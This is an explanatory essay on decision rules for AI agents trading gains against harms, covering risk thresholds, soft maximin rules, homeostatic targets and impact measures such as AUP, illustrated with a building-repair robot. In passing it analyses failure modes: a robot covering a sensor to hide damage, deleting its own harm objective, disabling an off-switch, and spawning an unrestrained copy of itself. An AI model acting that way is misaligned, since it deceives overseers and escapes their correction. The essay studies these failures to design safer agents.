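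This rule allows the woman to shoot either skier and the robot to do any one of the ten repairs. Tarsney proposes allowing a series of choices if the rule allows each choice judged separately. The woman may then shoot both skiers, and the robot may do all ten repairs at a total risk of 8.6%. The robot may also do a thousand repairs, with a 99.99% probability of killing someone.

Tarsney treats killing both skiers with one bullet as two choices, because the woman could have decided each skier's fate separately. But suppose each has a 40% chance of being innocent and she can only shoot both or neither. Shooting is then a single choice with a 64% chance of killing an innocent person, so she must not shoot. If she could also have shot them separately, she would have been allowed to kill both. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

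Tarsney tests the position with a series of small steps. It seems permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do it. One person may also do it a thousand times, whether over a lifetime, all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing one master button that does the same. In the next step, the master button is the only button, so the person makes a single choice. The risks are then linked so that exactly ten innocent people die, and finally the person knows their names. Anyone who accepts every step has to accept killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is where many choices become one.

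A 50% threshold also looks much too high for killing. Few people would want a judge to sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney presents this threshold only as the minimum caution that rationality requires, and leaves defenders of absolute rules free to argue for more. Stochastic dominance therefore explains how a threshold could arise, but it doesn't show that 1% is the right one for the robot.

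### Filtering and rounding

Barrington's own proposal is *filtered maximisation*. It gives each outcome an ordinary value and a separate *duty value*, which measures how well the agent has kept to its duties. The agent discards any act whose expected duty value is below a cut-off, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected ordinary value. If a death has a duty value of −1 and the cut-off is −0.01, a single repair passes with an expected duty value of −0.009, but a plan to do all ten fails with −0.09. With a cut-off of −0.1 for the skiers, shooting one passes with −0.09, but shooting both with one bullet fails with −0.18.

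*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a simplified version and recommends absolute constraints as a safeguard for AI systems whose goals may be wrong. The agent rounds the expected duty value to the nearest multiple of some number and uses ordinary value to break ties. If the robot rounds to the nearest 0.02, any risk of one death below 1% becomes zero. Because it rounds the expected harm and not the probability, the value for a 0.9% chance of killing fifty people stays well above zero. The robot still prefers the safer of two otherwise equal methods, because a death also lowers the ordinary value.

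Rounding alone would let an agent split one forbidden risk into many small ones. To prevent this, Barrington suggests rounding more finely after the agent has taken some risk. The woman might then shoot one skier but have to let the other's avalanche kill ten people, and the robot might stop after one repair. This is close to the sequence reply that Huemer criticised. Tarsney also objects that such an approach would forbid one person a risk that it allows another, only because the first has used more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

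The rule also violates the *sure-thing principle*: if you should choose X when some event happens, and also when it doesn't, you should choose X before you know. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. He has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger kills Amber and saves many people, so he must not do it. If an empty one comes up, pulling the trigger only frightens her, so he shouldn't do that either. But if he rounds a 1% risk of killing down to zero and enough lives are at stake, he should pull the trigger before he knows which chamber will come up. Caps on average harm lead to similar reversals.

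### What a designer has to choose

For the robot to do any useful work under a rule of this kind, its designer has to decide how much risk it may ignore. None of these arguments establishes that threshold. Barrington leaves it to the context, and Tarsney's 50% is only an upper limit. There is a stronger case for applying the threshold to expected harm than to probability alone, because a probability threshold would be the same whether one person or fifty might die.

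The time span can matter as much as the threshold. If the limit is 1% for each repair, the robot can do all ten. If the limit is 1% for a year with ten equally risky repairs, each may carry a risk of only about 0.1%, or about 0.01% if there are a hundred. A probability cap on a whole run is equally ambiguous until someone defines how long a run lasts. A running total of risk also favours earlier repairs, so the robot might use up its allowance on a dripping tap and have none left for the boiler.

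The designer must also decide whether to add up risk by robot or by building. If each robot has its own allowance, ten robots can do one repair each and expose the building to the same 8.6% risk. If the building has a single allowance, a plumber who worked there the day before may have used it up. Counting by building seems better for A and B, because the tenants face the total risk whoever causes it, but it requires a record of everyone's work and a limit high enough to permit essential repairs.

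Finally, the robot needs a rule for when every option is too risky. Suppose a gas leak raises the chance of a death to 20% under Wait, 20.1% under Careful and 24% under Fast. A fixed limit of 1% rules out all three, and strict priority selects Wait because its risk is 0.1 percentage points lower than Careful's. If the robot rounds to the nearest 2%, Wait and Careful tie at 20%, and it chooses Careful if the repair is worth the small extra risk.

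Rounding moves the sharp boundary but doesn't remove it. At 20.95% and 21.05%, the same two options would round to 20% and 22%, and the robot would wait. Barrington defends such boundaries by arguing that if gains could always justify a little more risk, the agent would simply be maximising expected value.

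## Can losses weigh more than gains without absolute priority?

A robot under strict priority ignores every gain as long as it can avoid some harm. A weighted sum penalizes the tenth unit of harm the same as the first. A and B may prefer something in between, with a small penalty for a little harm and a larger one for each further unit.

The earlier squared-harm score, the total gain minus a tenth of the square of the harm, works this way and selects Careful. The first unit of harm lowers the score by 0.1 points, the fifth by 0.9 and the tenth by 1.9. Other rules of this type build on two older ideas, maximin and loss aversion.

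### Maximin and loss aversion

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst value is highest. Each option's values here are its gain for A, its gain for B and its harm, counted as negative. The worst value is 0 for Wait, −5 for Careful and −10 for Fast, so the robot waits. Maximin gives the same result as strict priority here because only harm is negative, and larger gains would not change that.

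The result depends on where the owners set zero. Suppose the building has no heating, and A and B each count an unrepaired half as a loss of 6. Their gains all drop by 6, and the lists become (−6, −6, 0), (−4, −4, −5) and (3, −5, −10). The worst values are now −6, −5 and −10, so the robot chooses Careful. A weighted sum would rank the options as before, because all three totals fall by the same amount.

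Other rules need no zero point because they compare the options with each other. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, discuss two such rules for choices where the state of the world is unknown, and both work the same way with objectives in place of states. *Minimax regret* measures how far each option falls below the best available value on each objective, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Maximin safety* measures how far each option is above the worst available value on each objective, and selects the option whose smallest margin is largest. The largest shortfalls are 9 for Wait, 7 for Careful and 10 for Fast, and the smallest margins are 0, 2 and 0 in the same order, so both rules select Careful.

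Maximin safety has an odd weakness, though, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the robot's choice. Suppose the new option is a botched repair that gives A nothing, takes 5 from B and does 20 units of damage. It raises the smallest margin for Fast to 6 while Careful stays at 2, so the robot switches to Fast. Gulko and Leung see this sensitivity as a merit because people show it too. In an experiment they cite, 36% of 106 people preferred a good pen to $6 in cash, but 46% of 115 others did when the choice also included an ugly pen. In a repair robot, this sensitivity would be dangerous if adding a worse option made the robot less careful.

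The simplest form of loss aversion multiplies all losses by a fixed factor. With Kahneman and Tversky's median of 2.25, Careful scores 4 − 11.25 = −7.25 and Fast scores −12.5, so the robot waits. Harm is the only loss here, so the factor is a weight on harm, and no weight makes the robot choose Careful. For the robot to choose it, the penalty has to grow faster than the harm.

### Smooth versions of maximin

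Matthias Rolf, a computer scientist at Oxford Brookes University, proposed such a rule in 2020 under the name MORE, for Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials. If x₁, x₂ and so on are an option's values on the objectives, its score is

−(e^(−x₁) + e^(−x₂) + …)

Low values produce large exponentials, so the worst objective has the most influence. The list (2, 2) scores −0.27 and (4, 0) scores −1.02, although both add up to 4. Al-Husaini and Rolf explain in *Getting Priorities Right* (2022) that an agent can satisfy this rule only by achieving all its objectives in a balanced way, whereas under a weighted sum, achieving one objective can substitute for achieving another.

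MORE is a *soft maximin* rule, which gives the worst-off objective most of the weight but not all. Multiplying all the values by a large number beforehand brings it closer to strict maximin, and a small number brings it closer to a plain sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) warns that strict maximin can make a system overly conservative, and notes that the soft version requires the designer to choose this extra setting, called the temperature.

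Some smooth versions are unsafe to use because improving an objective can lower the score. Skalse and Abate describe one that averages the values, with exponentially larger weights on the lower ones. With a multiplier of 1, changing the list (0, 1) to (0, 3) lowers the score from 0.27 to 0.14, because the higher value gets so little weight. MORE avoids this because each of its terms improves whenever its objective does.

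Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed four further rules. Each converts the values on the separate objectives and then adds up the results:

- ELA (exponential loss aversion) is MORE with 1 added for each objective, so that a value of 0 counts as 0. The two always make the same choices.
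- SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) treats losses like ELA but counts a gain of x as ln(x + 1), which keeps growing, though ever more slowly.
- LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion) adds x itself to the ELA value, so every gain counts for slightly more than its full size.
- SEBA (squared error based alignment) counts ordinary objectives in full and subtracts the square of any harm.

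The table shows how these rules score the options if the robot measures harm in tens of units, so that Careful has a harm of 0.5 and Fast has a harm of 1. Wait scores 0 under every rule.

| Rule | A gain of x counts as | A loss of x counts as | Careful | Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | 1 − e^x | 1.08 | −0.09 | Careful |
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) | 1 − e^x | 1.55 | 1.28 | Careful |
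| LELA | x + 1 − e^(−x) | 1 − x − e^x | 4.58 | 8.91 | Fast |
| SEBA | x | −x² | 3.75 | 9 | Fast |

ELA and SFELLA agree here, but they differ in whether a large enough gain can justify more harm. Under SFELLA, the robot switches to Fast if A's gain from it rises from 9 to 13, but under ELA it never switches, because A's gain can never count for more than 1. With two owners, the gains always total less than 2, so any option with more than 11 units of harm is worse than waiting, however large its gains. ELA and MORE therefore contain a hidden absolute limit, similar to the ceiling some philosophers put on the value of lesser goods to keep strict priorities workable.

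### The scale problem

If the robot measures the same harm in single units instead of tens, it chooses Wait under all four rules. Under SFELLA, the 5 units of harm from Careful then count as −147, which no realistic gain could offset.

Under SFELLA, the robot chooses Careful if the designer divides the harm by any number between 4.3 and 11.9. With a smaller divisor it waits, and with a larger one it chooses Fast. Under the squared-harm score, it chooses Careful if the designer multiplies the squared harm by a number between 0.08 and 0.16. Both methods improve on the weighted sum, where no weight made the robot choose Careful, but the designer still has to find a number in the right range.

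Changing an objective's unit in a weighted sum changes only how much that objective counts relative to the others. With exponentials, it also changes how sharply the weight on further losses rises as losses grow. Smith and colleagues designed their rules for values that mostly lie between −3 and 3. They suggest, but have not tested, rescaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1.

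For the three options, this would mean dividing A's gains by 3.67, B's by 1 and the harm by 5. SFELLA then gives Careful −0.18 and Fast −4.46, so the robot waits. The suggested scale also depends on what other options the robot has. If it discovered a way to do a thousand units of damage, the average would rise and every smaller harm would count for less.

A designer can also adjust an objective's priority directly. Al-Husaini and Rolf do this with C-MORE, a version of MORE that subtracts a constant from an objective's value, creating an artificial deficit for the agent to make up. A constant of 5 multiplies that objective's exponential by e⁵, or about 148. In their experiments, agents had to explore a grid of 7 by 7 or 7 by 20 squares while maintaining their energy and health. Over ten runs of 100,000 steps each, agents using C-MORE explored widely and maintained their energy and health,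 while agents using a weighted sum explored too much and took unnecessary risks.

C-MORE makes priority gradual, but it doesn't remove the scale problem. Al-Husaini and Rolf chose the constants by hand. They also had to reshape the reward for curiosity before any of the algorithms they tested could explore successfully.

### Bottles, boxes and doors

Smith and colleagues tested their rules in four small simulated worlds that Vamplew and colleagues had designed for agents that should disturb their surroundings as little as possible. In *BreakableBottles*, an agent collects bottles at one end of a five-tile corridor and must deliver two at the other end. It can carry both together, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile in between, and dropped bottles break. The agent receives separate rewards for fast delivery and for keeping bottles off the floor. The researchers judged it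 by a third score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 50 points for each bottle left on the floor.

*UnbreakableBottles* is the same except that the agent can pick dropped bottles up again. In *Sokoban*, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quicker route pushes the box irreversibly into a corner. In *Doors*, the agent can walk around in ten moves, go straight through two doors in six moves and leave them open, or go through and close them behind it in eight moves, which gives the highest hidden score.

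Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every test 100 times. They compared the new rules with a plain sum and with a thresholded agent, which put avoiding harm first up to a set level. After training, the best new rule and the thresholded agent performed about equally well. The average hidden scores during training differed much more:

| Task | SFELLA | Thresholded | Plain sum | Plain sum, harm × 100 |
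|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

The thresholded agent did badly in BreakableBottles because in some runs it stopped getting better at deliveries at around episode 2,000 and caught up only at around episode 4,000. During training, agents take some actions at random, so an agent holding two bottles could easily drop one on the way. The thresholded agent avoided moving on because of this risk, but it couldn't put a bottle down either, so it did nothing useful until the random actions became rarer. SFELLA always gives some weight to finishing the job, so its agent kept learning both objectives.

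To test how much the scale of the rewards mattered, the researchers multiplied one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. When they rescaled the task reward, SFELLA did significantly better than the thresholded agent in 10 of 16 cases and significantly worse in 5. When they rescaled the harm, SFELLA did better in 6 of 16 and worse in 2. Multiplying the harm by 10 raised SFELLA's score in Sokoban from −10.29 to 10.92, but lowered it in BreakableBottles from 6.54 to 4.44.

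The last column of the table weakens the case for curved rules. A plain sum with the harm multiplied by 100 beat the unscaled thresholded agent on all four tasks, and beat or came close to SFELLA. Much of SFELLA's advantage over the plain sum may have come from how heavily it weighted harm rather than from its curved shape. The hidden score is a weighted combination of the task and the harm, which favours a plain sum with the right weight. A fairer test of the shape would need a task where the best compromise lies in a dent in the Pareto front, as Careful does.

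The researchers also tested whether SFELLA learned quickly because it is smooth, by rounding the values before applying the rule, which turns the curve into steps. In BreakableBottles, SFELLA scored 6.61 with harm rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 with harm rounded to the nearest whole unit, and 1.39 with harm rounded to the nearest hundred. These results fit the explanation, but coarse rounding also removes information about how much harm an action does, which could have contributed to the drop.

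Small worlds like these help explain why a rule fails. The stalled agent would have been much harder to explain in a complicated environment. But these worlds have only two objectives, the agents can try each situation many times, and the designers specify exactly what counts as harm. The results therefore can't show whether SFELLA would balance many objectives or behave safely in an unfamiliar building.

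### Food, drink and gold

The three researchers later compared SFELLA with MORE in a world that Rolf had designed. The agent gathers food on one tile and drink on another, and gathering either uses up some of the other. An agent using a plain sum settled on one resource to avoid the penalty for moving between them. SFELLA and MORE both kept food and drink in balance and spent about the same amount of time gathering.

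The difference appeared when the researchers added a tile with gold. The agent doesn't consume gold, but collecting it uses up food and drink. When gold was worth the same per visit as food, SFELLA didn't end up with significantly more of the three resources overall. The researchers then raised gold's value in stages to 16 times the original. At that value, SFELLA collected 413 more units of gold than MORE over the last 5,000 steps, while its food and drink levels fell only to about −2 on average.

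MORE spent 40 of those 5,000 steps on the gold tile. Beyond a certain point, it visited the tile less often as gold became more valuable, because a few visits brought the gold term close to its maximum. Whether this is a flaw depends on the objective. If gold stands for money, ignoring a large profit is wasteful. But an agent that gives up a little food and drink for gold would also accept a little flooding for a large enough profit.

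### Each step or the total?

A designer can apply a curved rule to each step's reward before the agent learns from it, or to the agent's *Q-values* (its estimates of each objective's total future reward) when it chooses an action.

Suppose each repair takes ten equal steps, and the robot uses SFELLA with harm measured in tens. If it applies the rule to each step and adds the results, Careful scores 3.13 and Fast scores 6.32, so it chooses Fast. If it applies the rule to the totals, it chooses Careful, as before. The curve is almost straight for small amounts, so ten small harms never reach the steep part, and a robot that applies the rule step by step can miss damage that builds up slowly.

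Applying the rule to Q-values can overlook the risk in a gamble, because a Q-value is an average. An even chance of 10 units of harm or none has the same Q-value as a certain 5 units, so SFELLA subtracts 0.65 for either. If the robot applied the rule to the harm it actually received, it would subtract 1.72 for the bad outcome and nothing for the other, an average of 0.86.

Smith and colleagues used Q-values in their main tests, then repeated the tests with curved rewards. In the repeated tests, SFELLA lost its lead in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the thresholded agent in Doors. The researchers had expected curved rewards to make the agent more cautious about large losses, and suggest that it may have stopped exploring altogether.

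Curved rewards add up to a single reward at each step, so by the theorem of Skalse and Abate they can't reproduce soft maximin over a whole run. Curved Q-values can if the agent also keeps running totals of its gains and losses. The food and drink tests included such totals, but in the bottles tests they did not improve results.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) presents a theory of *concave* rules, under which each extra unit of value counts for no more than the one before. Its examples include weighted sums and a penalised form of safety constraints.

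### Aiming for enough instead of more

Under all the rules so far, more of a gain is never worse. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) that this is wrong for many human needs. Animals keep their temperature, food and water within a healthy range, a process called *homeostasis*, and too much can be as harmful as too little. Eating twice as much also doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

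Pihlakas proposes giving each objective a target and penalising the squared distance from it. With values x, targets t and weights w, one such score is

−[w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …]

Suppose each owner needs a gain of 2, the target for harm is 0, the weights are all 1, and the robot measures harm in tens. Wait scores −8, Careful −0.25 and Fast −51. Fast does badly mainly because it gives A 7 more than A needs. Penalising the excess makes sense if the gain is warmth, because a flat that is 7 degrees too hot is uncomfortable, but it makes less sense if the gain is money saved. For goals like saving money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, such as the logarithm in SFELLA.

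In his view, targets would make an agent safer in other ways. Once its objectives were close to their targets, it could stop looking for further improvements. For example, an agent asked for 100 paperclips would have no reason to make a million. If the designers expected targets to change, the agent would also have less reason to resist when people changed them.

The targets have to be achievable, however. If B's target were set at 50, raising B's gain from 2 to 3 would improve the score by 95 points, and the robot would increase the damage from 5 units to as much as 97 to do it. Pihlakas acknowledges the problem and says designers may have to abandon some objectives. He also warns against balancing too often, since an agent that ran back and forth between food and water would collect little of either.

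A commenter raised a more fundamental objection, that an agent with modest goals may still create an agent whose goals are not modest. A lazy AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin might find guarding the bin too much effort, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself with the laziness removed. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability that the bin holds exactly 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

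Pihlakas replies that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also argues that the original would lose something by making the copy, because it would be responsible for the copy's side effects and should have other objectives that these would harm. This argument holds only if those objectives cover what the copy might do. A target limits the number of paperclips, but not the effort put into making sure that number is right. In some tests, language models drifted into maximising quantities they had been told to keep steady, which also suggests that stating a target may not be enough.

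### Designs that don't maximise at all

Under the squared-distance rule, the robot still maximises a score. In *aspiration-based* designs, the agent instead has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given value, the *aspiration*. The design requires equality because an agent that only had to reach *at least* that value could still maximise the total.

At each step, one such design works as follows:

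1. For every available action, work out the highest and lowest expected totals that could follow.
2. If no single action fits the aspiration, choose one that would fall short of it and one that would exceed it.
3. Pick between them at random, with odds that make the expected total exactly right.
4. Give the next step its own aspiration, adjusted to what has happened, and repeat.

If A and B want an expected gain of 6, the robot could choose Fast 60% of the time and Wait 40%, or Fast a third of the time and Careful otherwise. Both policies meet the aspiration, but the first does 10 units of damage nearly twice as often. The designers of this approach see the freedom to choose among such policies as its main advantage, since the agent can prefer those whose outcomes vary less or that disturb the world less. Without a further rule of that kind, an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature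 could meet its aspiration by randomising between an ice age and runaway warming.

The designers have proved that the method meets any achievable aspiration, provided the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. The proof applies to finite environments in which no state occurs twice. It does not cover agents that are still learning, or show whether the extra safety rules are good ones.

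### Do several objectives limit Goodhart's law?

Smith and colleagues proposed using several objectives partly to limit Goodharting, in which a system scores well on a measure in ways its designers never wanted. Their experiments did not test this directly. Pihlakas adds that more objectives make the problem worse only if those objectives are unbounded and the agent simply adds them up.

Curved rules give some protection against inflated gains. Suppose the robot could make A's gain appear to be 1,000 by doing 10 units of damage. A weighted sum with a weight of 1.5 on harm would score this option 986, far higher than any option without an inflated gain. ELA would score it −0.09, so the robot would prefer Careful. SFELLA falls between the two, with a score of 5.88, which is still higher than Careful's.

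If the robot can hide harm by covering the only moisture sensor, it can choose Fast and record none. Fast's SFELLA score then rises from 1.28 to 3.00, and even strict priority would allow that choice. If an independent measure, such as complaints from tenants, also counted against the robot, it would still gain by covering the sensor, but Careful would again score 1.55 and Fast 1.28. The second measure halves the damage but doesn't stop the cheating, and it works only if the robot can't tamper with both. A weighted sum would also benefit from a second measure, so the protection comes from having independent measures, not from the curve.

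The penalty also depends on how the designer divides the harm among objectives. Under SFELLA, 10 units of damage lower the score by 1.72 points if the designer records them under one objective, but by only 1.05 if the designer splits them evenly across ten. Pihlakas mentions a similar error, in which a large disadvantage to a group disappears when the designer measures it only as many small disadvantages to individuals.

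### Paralysis and tampering

With many objectives, almost any action will make at least one worse. Suppose a repair gives 19 tenants a gain of 1 each and a twentieth tenant a loss of 3. The total is 16, but the SFELLA score is −5.9, so the robot does nothing. Under strict maximin, the robot would refuse the repair even if the twentieth tenant lost only 0.01.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the curved rule rejects an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other plan is usable. This is a sensible use of the disagreement between the two rules, but with dozens of objectives the robot might have to ask about nearly every repair.

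An agent whose objectives conflict might also gain by disabling some of them. If the robot deleted its harm objective and then chose Fast, it would score 3.00 by its remaining objectives, more than it can score with the harm objective in place. The proposed defence is to make the agent judge every plan by its current objectives. Deleting the harm objective and choosing Fast scores only 1.28 by that standard, so the robot prefers Careful. Smith and colleagues consider this defence insufficient if the objective is as vague as "fulfil human preferences", because the agent could reinterpret it. They suggest building in several specific objectives that the agent must all satisfy.

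Steep penalties for losses make this problem more serious. An objective at −5 subtracts 147 points under SFELLA, and an agent that could switch it off would recover all 147, compared with only 5 under a plain sum. So the more strongly a rule protects the worst-off objective, the more the agent gains by removing that objective, unless the agent judges its plans by its present objectives.

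## How can a system avoid harms that nobody listed?

Caps, strict priorities and steep penalties cover only the harms that the designer wrote down. Suppose A and B list water damage as a harm but forget about the lift. The robot could then burn out the lift motor while repairing a pipe and still stay within its cap, follow its priorities and incur no penalty.

Nobody can write a complete list of the harms a system should avoid, though a longer list would help. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare this difficulty to the *frame problem*, the old puzzle in artificial intelligence of how to state everything an action does not change. A *side effect* is a change a system causes that its stated objective does not mention. To rule out every bad side effect, a designer would have to think of everything the system should leave alone.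 In practice, designers add a penalty when they see a system do something undesirable, but this doesn't prevent harms they haven't seen or foreseen.

### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only some of the things its owner values. The owner always prefers more of each, but they all require limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

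Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, everything the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those things further and use the freed resources to improve its score.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards these two, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system keeps shifting resources, and if nothing can fall below 0, it ends near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the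 start.

The second theorem shows that the robot will eventually push the owner's utility below any given level, whichever things the objective mentions, if two conditions hold. First, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if it goes far enough, as tends to happen when each further improvement is worth less or requires giving up more. Second, something the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough.

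The theorem assumes that the robot pursues its objective to the limit, and it does not show how soon the losses outweigh the gains. A robot that repairs one pipe and stops may never reach that point, just as the website was better off halfway. But an objective can also cause trouble through what it includes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal makes an agent stay there forever instead of going on to the real goal.

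One remedy is for the owner to keep updating the robot's objective. In the worst case, the owner has to switch the robot off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of one thing for a tiny improvement in another. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react, the owner can get steady improvement by always setting the objective to the things that currently matter most relative to the resources they use.

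The other remedy is for the robot to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Any improvement in its score is then a real improvement for the owner. It is hard, though, to hold constant things that nobody has named.

### Harm as a loss of options

*Impact measures* try to do this by exploiting the fact that damage usually gets in the way of many goals at once. A flooded cellar is bad for anyone who wants to store furniture there, service the boiler or sell the building. A robot that doesn't know which of these goals people have can still avoid changes that would hinder all of them. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task:

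task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The *baseline* is the state of the world that the designer uses for comparison, and β is the weight on the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase instead of going around it do not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

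A simple measure of distance is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But once it can't, further damage costs nothing, so breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state. Let R(x; s) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s, or 0 if it can't get there. If x is the current state and b is the baseline, the distance is

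d(x; b) = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

In one gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither choice is fully reversible, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the wrong side of the box.

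Suppose there are 20 states, γ is 1, pushing the box into the corner makes 12 of them unreachable, and pushing it right makes 2 unreachable. The distances are then 0.6 and 0.1. With β at 10, the penalties are 6 and 1, so the agent should push the box right even if that longer route scores 2 points less. If the distance depended only on getting back to the start, the penalty would be 10 either way, and the agent would choose the corner. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the simple measure pushed the box into the corner, while those with relative reachability almost always avoided it.

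### Compared with what?

A natural baseline is the agent's starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it. Nobody can restore eaten sushi, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This behavior is called *interference*. Similarly, A and B's robot might stop a tenant from removing her own old carpet.

The designer can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break, the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent can collect the reward for the rescue and then return the world to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called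 *offsetting*.

To prevent offsetting, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there incurs no penalty. The drawback is that the results of the agent's earlier actions also become part of the baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the designer adds a forecast of what happens when the agent does nothing further, the agent incurs a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it.

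Doing nothing can also be a very bad standard for measuring harm. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash, which would spill any coffee on board anyway, so measured against that crash, the penalty for spilling coffee on the seats is zero.

Krakovna and colleagues adopted the step-by-step baseline in a 2019 revision of their paper, but in 2020 the door example led them to recommend a baseline that runs from the start. I think neither baseline can work in every case, because closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both return the world to how it would have been without the agent. To tell these two actions apart, the agent has to know that its owner wants both vases intact.

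Vamplew and colleagues measure impact with a *potential*, a number that rises as the surroundings become more like a reference state, such as the starting state. The reward at each step is the change in this potential. If opening a door lowers the potential by 1 and closing it raises it by 1, an agent that closes the door behind it loses nothing overall. Without discounting, the changes add up to the difference between the final and initial potentials, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by spreading the damage over many steps. This reward is separate from the task reward, so the researchers could combine the two with thresholded priority. If the reference is the starting state, however, the agent again has a reason to interfere with people's changes.

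### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces the list of reachable states with a set of *auxiliary goals*. For each one, the agent estimates how much reward it could get in future if it pursued that goal alone. If Qᵢ(a) is this value for goal i after action a, the agent maximises

R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(wait)| / ΣQᵢ(wait)

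Here R(a) is the ordinary reward, and λ is the weight on the penalty.

Suppose A and B's robot has three auxiliary goals: using the cellar, heating the flats and running the lift. It could get 10 points on each if it waits. Careful would lower the three values by 5 points in total, and Fast by 10. At λ = 15, the penalties are 2.5 and 5, so Careful scores 1.5 and Fast scores 5. At λ = 45, Careful scores −3.5 and Fast −5, so the robot waits.

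A weighted sum gave these same scores with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 on harm, and again no λ makes the robot choose Careful. AUP can detect harm that nobody listed, but it doesn't change how the robot weighs that harm against gains. If A and B want Careful, they still need something like a cap on the penalty or a threshold.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. Five such goals were enough for the agent to avoid trapping a crate in a corner. This supports the idea that very different goals depend on many of the same things. The table shows which versions behaved as intended.

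| Version | Keeps crate usable | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Does not offset | Does not interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction since the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
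| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The version of relative reachability in this test used the baseline of inaction since the start and counted only decreases. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also have passed every test with the other design choices. The planning agents also had a perfect model of their world, which a robot in a real building would not have.

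The off-switch results show why AUP penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue every goal for longer, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage this.

Looking only one step ahead also makes the agent underestimate this change. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the agent is penalized for a change of only 1 point. The planning version instead compares the results after several steps of doing nothing, by which time the idle agent would be off.

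### Leaving room for the next task

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a related measure by assuming that someone may later want the agent to do another task in the same place. The agent receives a bonus for how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task. If it breaks a vase, it loses the bonus for every task that needs the vase.

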